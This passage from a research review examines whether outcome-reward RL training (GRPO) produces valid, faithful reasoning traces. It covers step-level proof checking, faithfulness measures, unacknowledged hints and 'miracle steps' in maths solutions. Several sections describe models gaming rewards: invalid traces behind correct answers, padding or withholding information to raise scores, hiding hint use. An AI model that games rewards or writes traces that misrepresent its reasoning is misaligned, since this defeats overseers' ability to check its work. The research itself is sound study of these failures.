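| Branching corridors without loops | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 | 77.6 → 88.0 |
| Randomly placed walls | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 | 45.6 → 38.7 |

With randomly placed walls, reasoning got worse even by the measure that rises with accuracy. Differences between the starting models may explain why the corridor results were different. Before GRPO, almost every correct answer from the corridor model had a valid trace, so there were few invalid traces with correct answers for GRPO to reinforce. Nearly a fifth of the random-wall model's correct answers had invalid traces.

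Valid traces weren't necessary for high accuracy, either. Another model learned from corridor mazes paired with traces from unrelated mazes. None of the traces it generated was valid, but after GRPO it solved 99.5% of the corridor mazes.

### Making each step checkable

PRoSFI has the model think in ordinary language and then list its deductions in a fixed format. The prompt includes a formal version of each premise. Each step has an identifier, its dependencies (the premises or earlier steps it uses), a conclusion written as a formula, and the name of a logical rule. A step must have fewer than five dependencies, and the last step must match an answer option.

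After the model finishes, a program passes each step to a prover. If the dependencies are $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and the conclusion is $c$, the step is valid when

$$d_1 \land d_2 \land \dots \land d_n \land \neg c$$

is unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible situation makes all the dependencies true and the conclusion false. The reward then depends on both the answer and the steps:

| Response | Reward |
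|---|---|
| Correct answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, at least one step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 0.1 |
| Invalid format or other failure | 0 |

Suppose that in the Sawyer problem, the model concludes that Sawyer has good dance skills and lists two dependencies for this step: Sawyer is a performer, and if he is a performer, he either has good dance skills or is a musician, but not both. The prover finds a counterexample in which Sawyer is a musician without good dance skills. Both dependencies hold in that case but the conclusion is false, so the step fails.

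The conclusion is true in the original problem, and the final answer is still correct. An outcome reward would give the response 1, while PRoSFI gives it 0.3. To earn the full reward, the model must establish that Sawyer is not a musician and then list that step as a dependency.

GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, which magnifies the difference between the answer-only reward and PRoSFI. Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two fully verified proofs, four correct answers with a bad step, and two wrong answers. Under the answer-only reward, all six rollouts with correct answers get an advantage of +0.58. Under PRoSFI, the verified proofs get +1.68 and the four flawed rollouts get −0.37, so training discourages them.

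If none of the six correct rollouts passes verification, each receives a reward of 0.3 and their advantage is +0.58 again. PRoSFI then acts like an ordinary outcome reward, which lets a weak model improve its answers before it can write complete proofs. However, PRoSFI also keeps reinforcing flawed proofs on any problem where the model never produces a verified one.

### Results with verified steps

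The table also includes ProverQA-Extra, a set of 128 harder problems that Chen and colleagues generated for testing. It includes a third method as well, in which the model had to write complete proofs in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics.

| Test set | Training method | Accuracy (%) | Soundness (%) | Sound share of correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Answer only | 91.31 | 21.97 | 24 |
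| Hard | Full Lean proofs | 92.29 | 33.11 | 36 |
| Hard | PRoSFI | 92.97 | 76.07 | 82 |
| Extra | Answer only | 86.96 | 11.87 | 14 |
| Extra | Full Lean proofs | 83.15 | 10.45 | 13 |
| Extra | PRoSFI | 91.94 | 56.10 | 61 |

On the hard set, PRoSFI raised soundness by 54 points over answer-only training, while accuracy differed by less than two points. On the Extra set, more than a third of PRoSFI's responses still had a correct answer but an unsound trace.

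The checker can also help select sound responses after training. When Chen and colleagues sampled several PRoSFI responses and kept one that passed the check, soundness rose with the number of samples. Majority voting among the answer-only model's responses did not raise soundness in this way, since voting on answers can't identify which traces are sound.

They repeated the comparison on Knights and Knaves puzzles from *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In one two-person puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. Zoey must therefore be a knave, so her statement is false and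 Oliver is a knight.

Training used puzzles with three to seven people, and testing used two to eight. On eight-person puzzles, answer-only training reached 94.25% accuracy and 47.94% soundness, compared with 97.38% and 80.94% for PRoSFI. PRoSFI's soundness was at least 21 percentage points higher at every puzzle size.

After answer-only training, 46% of responses reached the correct answer with an unsound trace. Guessing can't explain this, because eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 combinations and only one is correct. The model may recover from a faulty elimination by testing a proposed solution against everyone's statements, which is easy to do. Chen and colleagues give no soundness figures for the untrained model, so these results don't show whether answer-only training improved its reasoning on these puzzles.

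### Why full Lean proofs failed

Lean can check an entire proof, but the 7-billion-parameter model was poor at writing Lean. When it was asked to write a Lean proof after its ordinary reasoning, only 13.77% of its responses on the hard set and 4.35% on the Extra set earned the full reward. GRPO therefore had few verified proofs to reinforce and little information about which reasoning steps were valid.

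Even the scripts that compiled were of limited use. They often consisted of one generic command, such as `simp`, which makes Lean try to simplify the goal automatically. A successful `simp` shows that the statement is provable but reveals little about the argument the model wrote beforehand. PRoSFI has the model state each intermediate conclusion and leaves the formal proof of each one to the prover.

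The paper's text says that training with Lean gave lower accuracy and soundness than answer-only training, but its table shows this only for the Extra set. On the hard set, accuracy was about a point higher and soundness 11 points higher, so training with Lean may have helped somewhat on problems closer to those in the training data.

### How far to trust the soundness gain

The prover supplied the reward, but a language model judged soundness. Chen and colleagues checked the model's verdicts by hand on ten responses from each method. The verdicts were correct for all ten answer-only responses, nine of which had an error. Among the PRoSFI responses, three were fully correct, five contained invalid deductions, and two had only minor faults. The judge was too strict about those two, which had an unnecessary premise and a misnamed rule. Seven faulty responses out of ten is far above the 24%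 failure rate on the hard set, so this sample can be used to check the judge but not to estimate PRoSFI's error rate.

Some of the 54-point gain could also come from PRoSFI's output format rather than its reward. PRoSFI's responses list their steps and dependencies explicitly, which may make them easier for a judge to follow. Chen and colleagues don't report an answer-only run with the same structured format.

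Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, did use one format for every method. Because Chen and colleagues hadn't released their code, they wrote their own version of PRoSFI and used a solver to measure the share of steps that were valid. On their hard problems, with the same base model, the results were much weaker:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Valid steps (%) |
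|---|---|---|
| Answer-only GRPO | 23.45 | 48.85 |
| PRoSFI, rewritten | 38.61 | 47.84 |
| PROOF-R1 | 44.89 | 58.74 |

In this comparison, PRoSFI improved the answers but not the steps. But it isn't a close replication. Zhang and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters and, if the original batch size of 64 counts questions, used about a seventh as many questions. Their accuracy was so far below the original that the runs probably differed in other important ways too. Even so, the result leaves the size of PRoSFI's benefit uncertain.

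The paper's own method, PROOF-R1, scores each step separately. It traces back from the final answer to find the steps that the answer depends on, and gives only those steps credit when the answer is correct. However, a valid step among them can still be penalised when an error elsewhere makes the answer wrong.

If formal checking verifies that each step follows from the premises or from earlier verified steps, then the final conclusion is guaranteed to follow from the premises. Zhang and colleagues list the conditions for this guarantee, including formulas that match the original sentences, premises that don't contradict one another, and a correct parser and solver.

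The guarantee covers only the listed steps. In PRoSFI, the model first thinks in free form, and the prover never checks that thinking. A model could reason badly at this stage and then write a valid proof of the answer. The prover also tests whether a conclusion follows, so a model could pass by stating a valid conclusion without having worked out why it follows.

Valid steps can also be useless. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, reward a step only if it is valid and adds something that the earlier steps didn't already imply. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 73.71% with their full reward, about 67% with the best answer-only reward, and 61.42% with the full reward minus its novelty component. Removing that component also lengthened the model's correct solutions from 22 steps to 35, although 98% of the steps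 the solver could read were still valid.

All of this requires a formal version of the problem. ProverQA includes one because its creators wrote the formulas before the sentences. Ali and colleagues have the model translate the clues, and the solver can confirm that the translation has exactly one solution but not that it matches the clues. Ordinary language is harder to translate because it can be ambiguous and often relies on unstated background knowledge. Where no reliable translation exists, developers who want to reward reasoning steps have to estimate each step's quality with a trained model or by sampling continuations.

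## Forty procedural tasks: reasoning the model does not use

A trace can pass every logical check even if the model settled on its answer first and wrote the argument afterwards. In a paper published in April 2026 and presented at ICML that year, Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its trace and whether a reader could work out the answer from the trace alone. After ordinary GRPO training on forty kinds of puzzle, the traces often failed one or both tests, even where accuracy had improved.

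### Two tests on one small sum

For causal importance, let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer when its trace stops after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after the full trace. Yu and colleagues compare the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$\text{JS}(p_k, p_T) = H\!\left(\frac{p_k+p_T}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_k)+H(p_T)}{2}$$

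$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$, the event here being that the model gives its original answer. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for probabilities of 0 and 1. Causal importance is the average over all cuts:

$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

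The sufficiency test gives GPT-4o-mini the trace with the answer deleted, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the two replies are the same and 0 if they differ.

Suppose the question is "What is 7 × 6 − 5?" and the model answers 37. Here are two traces it might write, with invented probabilities for cuts after each quarter:

| Trace | Probability of 37 after each quarter | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
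|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 6 = 42, and 42 − 5 = 37" | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.005 | 1 |
| "Multiply the first two numbers, then subtract the third" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.54 | 0 |

In the first row, the model would have answered 37 almost from the start, so cutting the trace changes little. But a reader can work out "42 − 5" without seeing the question. In the second row, the divergence is 0.71 at each of the first three cuts and 0 at the last, which averages 0.54. The model needed this trace, but a reader who hasn't seen the question has no numbers to multiply.

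Neither test checks whether the reasoning is valid or the answer is right. A low causal importance score can also mislead when a trace is long. If the probability jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 at the second of ten tokens and stays there, the score is 0.07, even though the start of the trace decided the answer. A model that solves a problem early and uses the rest of its trace to check the result would therefore score much like one that ignored its reasoning.

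### What GRPO did to the traces

The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a library of more than 100 programs that Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced in *REASONING GYM*. Each program generates unlimited new problems of one type and checks the answers. Yu and colleagues chose 40 types on which Qwen2.5-3B started with middling accuracy, including ciphers, small sudokus, equations and geometry. They favored tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no questions, which are easy to guess. For each task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight rollouts per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

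Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. An outcome reward therefore doesn't reliably produce reasoning that the model uses, though these results don't show that it generally destroys such reasoning.

Tasks that started with better traces tended to finish with better ones. The rank correlation between starting and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, where 1 means the tasks kept the same order. Gains in accuracy were correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but had no clear relation to changes in causal importance (0.17). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

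Accuracy improved on both the advanced geometry task and the matrix task, but the reasoning changed in different ways. One geometry problem is to find a triangle's orthocentre, the point where its three altitudes meet. As training went on, the model wrote out slopes and line equations and then worked out where the lines cross. Both scores rose. The matrix task gives a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as mirroring the grid, deleting a row or replacing every 8 with a 6. There the traces shrank to restatements of the instructions, with no intermediate grids, and both scores fell. An extreme case is Llama 3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells. By the end of training, its whole trace was the prompt's placeholder text, "reasoning process here".

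### Training the model to answer without a trace

If a model doesn't use its traces, it should learn just as well without them. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B again on the same tasks, this time prompting it to answer immediately and allowing it no reasoning tokens. They then subtracted this model's final accuracy from that of the model trained to reason.

On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the model that wrote traces did about five points worse on average (a difference of −0.053). On tasks where at least one measure ended high, it did 18 points better. The control doesn't depend on the details of either formula, so it is good evidence that the low-scoring traces contributed nothing to accuracy.

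It also suggests why traces decay. Suppose a rollout's chance of success is the same whatever the trace $\tau$ contains, so that every trace has the same expected advantage $c$. The average push that the reward gives to the trace is then

$$\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q) = c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau \mid q) = c\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

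The probabilities of all traces always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The reward still trains the model to give correct answers, but on average it neither preserves nor improves the reasoning. The trace can drift as training on the answers changes the parameters that produce both.

Writing out the steps can also lower accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gets a matrix problem right 60% of the time when its trace is vague and it works out the answer internally. If it writes out five operations and gets each one right 88% of the time, it gets all five right only 53% of the time, so GRPO will reinforce the vague traces. If it got each step right 95% of the time, the written method would succeed 77% of the time, and GRPO would reinforce that instead. This is the condition in Wen and colleagues' theorem, that training strengthens good reasoning only if good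 reasoning leads to more right answers. The condition would also explain why tasks with good initial traces tended to keep them. The five-point deficit is consistent with it, though a gap that small could have other causes. Written reasoning similarly lowered accuracy on many of the image questions.

Causal importance and sufficiency both tended to be higher where traces were longer, but GRPO's bias toward short correct responses does not seem to explain the unused reasoning. Yu and colleagues also trained models on five tasks with Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by response length, and the traces were much the same. On the small sudokus, the 3-billion-parameter model still only restated the rules.

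### Other models and harder mathematics

The results varied with model size. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, most tasks ended with low causal importance and low sufficiency. With the 7B model, causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks, but sufficiency generally improved. Llama 3.2-3B also scored low, so the problem isn't limited to Qwen models. Geometry results weren't always good either, and the appendix describes a model whose orthocentre trace shrank from a definition of altitudes to an instruction to use the formula. The appendix identifies the model as Qwen2.5-3B, but that contradicts the main results and is probably a mistake for one of the other models.

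On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, training improved everything that Yu and colleagues measured. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems are probably too hard for the model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, so better reasoning leads to more reward.

The sample trace from this run shows how much the two measures leave out. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5) and an area of 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of those corners lie outside the region, but the triangle's area also happens to be 4.5. A reader could easily recover the answer from the base and height in the trace.

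*Correlation or Causation* (2025) also reports a benefit from GRPO. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, using an outcome reward on mathematics problems. It tested the model on three sets of logic questions for a causal chain in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. The model showed this pattern on one set before GRPO and on all three afterwards. Since the training problems were mathematical and fine-tuning came first, this fits with Yu and colleagues' results on MATH and on fine-tuning.

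### What the comparison with DPO measured

In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) concluded that GRPO shows promise for making reasoning more faithful. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They used four versions of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and problems from GSM8K.

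At 14 billion parameters, the two methods had almost the same accuracy, 75.5% for GRPO and 74.0% for DPO. GRPO's traces scored higher on both measures of faithfulness. One used a language-inference model to test whether the trace entailed a reference explanation (0.491 for GRPO, 0.314 for DPO), and the other used a larger model to rate the trace's coherence and correctness (0.748 and 0.576). Neither measure tested whether altering the trace changed the answer. A model that worked out the answer first and then wrote a flawless justification would score well on both, so the results don't conflict with those of Yu and colleagues.

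The reward may not have been a pure outcome reward. Two of its four parts rewarded formatting, and a third gave tiered credit for how close the answer was. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the fourth, "numerical validation", as a bonus for consistent numerical reasoning within the trace. If it worked as described, training rewarded the reasoning directly. But a Hugging Face tutorial by Azarkhalili, *Advanced GRPO Fine-tuning for Mathematical Reasoning with Multi-Reward Training*, uses the same tags and four very similar rewards, and its number reward depends only on the final answer. Mohammadi and colleagues don't say whether they used this code, so it is unclear whether their reward depended on anything in the trace besides its format.

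Mohammadi and colleagues also give no scores for the untrained models, so their comparison can show that GRPO did better than DPO but not that it improved on the starting point. At 3 billion parameters, GRPO's accuracy was 5.5% and DPO's was 16.5%, while Stojanovski and colleagues measured 76.2% for the same model before any such training. The prompts differed, but a gap that large points to a failure in training or in reading the answers. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that using the same training settings for every model size caused the problem.

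### Fine-tuning on a few expert traces

Vague traces might persist because the model seldom writes good ones for GRPO to reinforce. To test this, Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including the matrix task, futoshiki and small sudokus. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of them. This stage trained only the text of the trace, not the answer. Then they ran GRPO with the usual outcome reward. The approximate scores at the end were:

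| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Both measures rose during GRPO, whereas the same reward had made them fall without the expert traces. As in the maze experiment, the result depended heavily on how the model reasoned before reinforcement learning began.

Accuracy also improved, from a plateau of about 30% without expert traces to roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The control without traces therefore showed only that the model's own traces didn't help on these tasks, not that reasoning couldn't. Vague traces were a local optimum, better than the clumsy working the model could already write but worse than a method it almost never tried. GRPO can only reinforce what the model samples, so a few outside examples can make a large difference.

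### Rewarding the two measures

For the second remedy, which does not require an expert, Yu and colleagues added either the sufficiency score or the causal importance score to the outcome reward. They estimated causal importance from ten cuts per trace to save computation. A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same. In three extra runs with a causal importance bonus, accuracy rose more slowly at first than with ordinary GRPO but ended close to it.

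Unlike the bonus in GRPO-CARE, this one can also go to wrong answers. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace gets the same total reward as a right answer with an insufficient one. If a group of four rollouts contains one of each combination, the total rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the two rollouts with a reward of 1 get an advantage of zero.

A model could also pass the sufficiency test by copying the question into its trace, which would defeat the purpose of withholding the question. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter test, used only for evaluation, that removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. The gains from training remained under this test, so copying can't explain all of them. In a separate check, a language model found more concrete steps and explicit calculations in the traces.

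Traces with more steps didn't always have better ones. In one task, the model must find the fewest swaps that make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. In a sample trace after training with the sufficiency reward, the model counted ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns and concluded that the minimum was −1. In another, after training with the causal importance reward, it listed dozens of unexplained numbers and arrived at 557. Both traces are nonsense, even though a reader can follow the first to its answer and the second may well have determined what the model answered.

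The causal importance formula also lets a model raise its score by withholding useful information, because the score is highest when the original answer stays improbable until the very end. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from a different team, reports signs of this in Google's Gemma-3-4B. The team trained the model on two kinds of ReasoningGym puzzle and gave the bonus only to correct rollouts. Adding the causal importance reward cut the average trace to 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the outcome reward alone. The share of steps that a judge considered informative fell from 52% to 31%.

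Their alternative is to shuffle the lines of a trace instead of cutting it. A frozen copy of the starting model scores how probable the answer is after the original trace and after two shuffled versions, and correct rollouts get a larger bonus the more the shuffling hurts. All the words are still there, so leaving information out no longer pays. The table gives accuracy on five kinds of puzzle that were not in training, where the untrained model scored 37.0%:

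| Training puzzles | Outcome reward only | With causal importance | With shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and colleague relations, and number grids | 41.8 | 34.2 | 46.8 |
| Number grids only | 39.2 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Five kinds of game | 40.8 | 39.2 | 41.0 |

The causal importance reward was therefore not consistently harmful, and with number grids alone it helped. Shuffling did best in all three settings, though by a negligible margin in the last. It can also miss reasoning that the model used. If an answer rests on several independent facts, their order doesn't matter, so the trace could score close to zero. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into a trace and checks whether the model's continuation follows them.

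The CRoS experiments also tested whether a model's trace acknowledges using a hint. The researchers added a wrong answer to a question, for example as a suggestion from the user, and looked at cases where the model switched to it. The trace acknowledged the hint in 20.2% of these cases before training, 18.8% after outcome-only GRPO, 10.7% with the causal importance reward and 34.0% with shuffling. But the model trained with shuffling also followed wrong hints more often than the outcome-only model (21.8% versus 13.9%) and declined unanswerable questions less often. The researchers suggest that a model which relies more on its trace is also more easily influenced by whatever gets into the trace.

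## Written mathematics solutions: errors hidden behind correct answers

After GRPO, one of Yu and colleagues' models gave the correct area in its answer but had worked it out for the wrong shape. Four studies have looked for such errors systematically by checking the working behind correct answers to mathematics problems, and all four found many. Only one of them measured the same model before and after RLVR, so most of this evidence can't show whether training made the working better or worse.

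### Answers that appear from nowhere

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems with an outcome reward, using PPO instead of GRPO. Four annotators then read the trained model's solutions, four for each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, and sorted the flaws in those that reached correct answers into six types.

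A *miracle step* is a jump to a correct result that no valid derivation supports. In one example, the model wrote the equation

$$a+b+c+d-437-2\cdot 234-3x=3600$$

and solved it to get $x=-827$. Its next step gave $x=73$, the correct answer. The numbers match an AIME 2024 problem about the possessions of a town's 900 residents, in which the four letters add up to 2,024. With 900 on the right-hand side the equation does give 73, but the model never made that correction.

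| Flaw | Example where the answer is still right | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$, and the solution is $x=2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests $n=1,2,3$ and declares a rule true for every $n$ | 21 |
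| Miracle step | Solves for $x$, gets −827, then writes 73 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the shape with the largest area | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Mang and colleagues also classify crossing out the sixes in 16/64 as a numerical coincidence. The six types of error are not equally serious. A missing check that $x$ isn't zero is easy to add, whereas a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported.

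To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. The list included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. For an AIME problem, 64 blind guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. They suspect that the model memorised many of these answers during pretraining, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Because the correct answer could be anywhere on the list, the flawed working may still have helped the model choose it.

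Stronger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The annotators took 32 questions that the trained model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning and gave them to leading models of 2025. They found flawed reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions were chosen because they had already led to flawed solutions, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

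### Marking solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues then replaced the answer check with a mark for the whole solution:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. The rubric has to accept any valid method, and its criteria target the six flaws. For example, it requires explicit links between steps, which a miracle step lacks.
2. Gemini uses the rubrics to mark a large set of solutions of varying quality.
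3. Those marks train a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, the rubric reward model, to predict the mark from the problem, the rubric and the solution.
4. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the predicted mark divided by ten.

A correct answer with a gap in its argument might therefore earn 0.6 instead of 1. But 17.6% of the correct answers that the rubric reward model gave ten out of ten still had flawed reasoning.

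The rubric-trained model produced 50 miracle steps, 71% fewer than the 175 produced by the model trained on answers alone. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more places to make mistakes. With Gemini as the judge, CoT-Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 26.7% with the answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward.

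Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and judged these results, so the findings depend heavily on its reliability. It caught 97% of the flawed solutions that human annotators identified, but the annotators accepted about a quarter of the solutions it flagged. The counts of each flaw also exclude solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so they miss errors that the rubric can't detect.

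The human labels show a smaller improvement. With four responses per problem from each model, annotators found 251 sound solutions and 152 flawed ones among the answer-trained model's correct answers, compared with 304 sound and 153 flawed for the rubric-trained model. The flawed share of correct answers fell from 38% to 33% because the rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions. The number of flawed solutions didn't fall in this sample, though the rubric reward may have replaced serious flaws with minor ones.

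Both models had been trained with reinforcement learning. Mang and colleagues give no counts for the base model, so their results can't show whether the answer reward created miracle steps, made them more common or failed to remove them.

### Steps that fit together but prove nothing

The study with a before-and-after comparison is much smaller. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K's grade-school word problems. GPT-4o translated each solution into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements about objects and their properties, and checked it for false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic slips and formatting errors. The researchers call a solution coherent if its answer is correct and it has none of these errors.

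They treat coherence as a local property, a matter of steps that contain no visible mistake and fit with the steps around them. Validity is stricter, because the whole argument has to establish the answer. Consider an invented problem. A class of 20 children has 12 girls, and half the girls and a quarter of the boys play chess. How many children play chess? The answer is 6 + 2 = 8. A model could reach it like this:

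1. Let $n$ be the number of boys.
2. There are 20 children and 12 are girls, so $n = 20 - 12$.
3. This gives $n = 8$.
4. The number of children who play chess is $n$.
5. The answer is 8.

The subtraction is right, and no line contradicts the one before it. But $n$ means the number of boys in line 1 and the number of chess players in line 4, and the solution never uses the half or the quarter. A checker that looks only at neighbouring steps could approve this solution. To reject it, the checker has to compare line 4 with line 1 and the question.

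Samineni and colleagues report that coherence improved after GRPO, most of all on problems that the model solved only after training, where it rose from 0% to about 85%. The starting figure had to be zero because the definition counts every wrong answer as incoherent. A fairer comparison uses problems that the model solved both before and after training. Coherence improved on these too, to as much as 96%. This comparison still favours the trained model when it covers several responses per problem, because a problem passes if any one correct response is free of errors, and a model that is right more often has more chances to pass.

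GPT-4o was also a weak grader. Its labels were right for only 57.8% of a human-labelled test set. Half the solutions in that set had no error, so a grader that never reported an error would have scored about 50%.

A similar experiment suggested the opposite. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained the same model on the same dataset with GRPO and rated whether each trace was logically well formed, regardless of its answer. The share of well-formed traces fell from 56% before training to 40% after training that rewarded only answers. The difference amounts to seven questions out of 45 in a single training run, and the team had prompted the untrained model to answer directly. Together, the two experiments leave it unclear whether an answer reward improves or worsens the written reasoning of a model this small.

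### Checking every step with a program

Judges would matter less if a program could check solutions to ordinary word problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to check solutions to artificial grade-school problems generated by iGSM. iGSM first builds a graph of which quantities depend on which, then turns the graph into sentences, so the correct inputs for each step of a solution are known.

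In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ. The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and the number of salivary glands in each manatee equals the number of manatees in each marsh. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The correct solution is:

- Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21
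- Glands per manatee: 21
- Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16
- Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14

A program checks that the solution defines every name before using it, that each step takes exactly the inputs in the graph, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. Suppose the model calculates organs per manatee by adding 18 to the number of *manatees per marsh*. That number is 21, the same as the correct input, so the total is unchanged, but the step fails the check because it uses the wrong quantity.

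Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on correct solutions of up to 15 operations, without reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, harder than any in training, the share was 31.6% (750 of 2,376). Just over half of those 750 traces had no faulty arithmetic or undefined names, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

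Most of these hidden errors left the final answer correct only by luck. In 234 traces the model used a wrong quantity that had the right value or led to the right result, and in 119 it later multiplied a wrong value by zero. With only 23 possible values and many zeros, such coincidences are much more common here than in ordinary mathematics, so the 31.6% figure is a poor guide to other kinds of problem. The experiment does show that a model trained only on valid solutions can start writing invalid ones when problems get harder.

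The counts also allow a rough test of the condition in Wen and colleagues' theorem. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. With GRPO applied at this point, a valid trace would have an average advantage of about +0.72 and an invalid one about −0.53. An answer reward should therefore favour valid traces at first, as Wen and colleagues found on AIME. Puduppully and colleagues didn't run that experiment, and the average could hide errors that almost never change the answer.

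### Rewarding what rollouts have in common

Most problems have no dependency graph to check solutions against. Son and colleagues looked for a sign of flawed reasoning that is easier to obtain, using the rollouts that GRPO already samples. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem in the Minerva benchmark from a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained with GRPO. For 126 problems, they paired the correct solution most similar to the other correct ones with the least similar one. Annotators, who didn't know which was which, found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 35% of the least typical solutions and 22% of the most typical. The largest difference was in internal contradictions.

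Their method, ROAR (Rollout-Agreement Reward), turns this pattern into a reward. The similarity of two traces is the average of two scores:

$$s(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{meaning}}(i,j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,s_{\text{words}}(i,j)$$

The first score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. The second measures how many tokens the two texts share. The agreement score of trace $i$ is its average similarity to the other traces in its group of $K$:

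$$a_i=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(i,j)$$

During training, the comparison covers all rollouts in the group, including wrong ones, but only correct rollouts receive $a_i$ as a bonus. A correct answer earns a reward of 2, and correct formatting earns 1.

Son and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 7,000 problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. In their main comparison, ROAR reached an average accuracy of 55.5%, which was 6.0 points above GRPO and 5.5 above GRPO-CARE. Repeating the GRPO comparison with other random seeds gave a very different picture:

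| Training seed | GRPO | ROAR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (main result) | 49.5 | 55.5 | +6.0 |
| 0 | 53.2 | 53.3 | +0.1 |
| 7 | 52.2 | 51.3 | −0.9 |
| Average | 51.6 | 53.4 | +1.7 |

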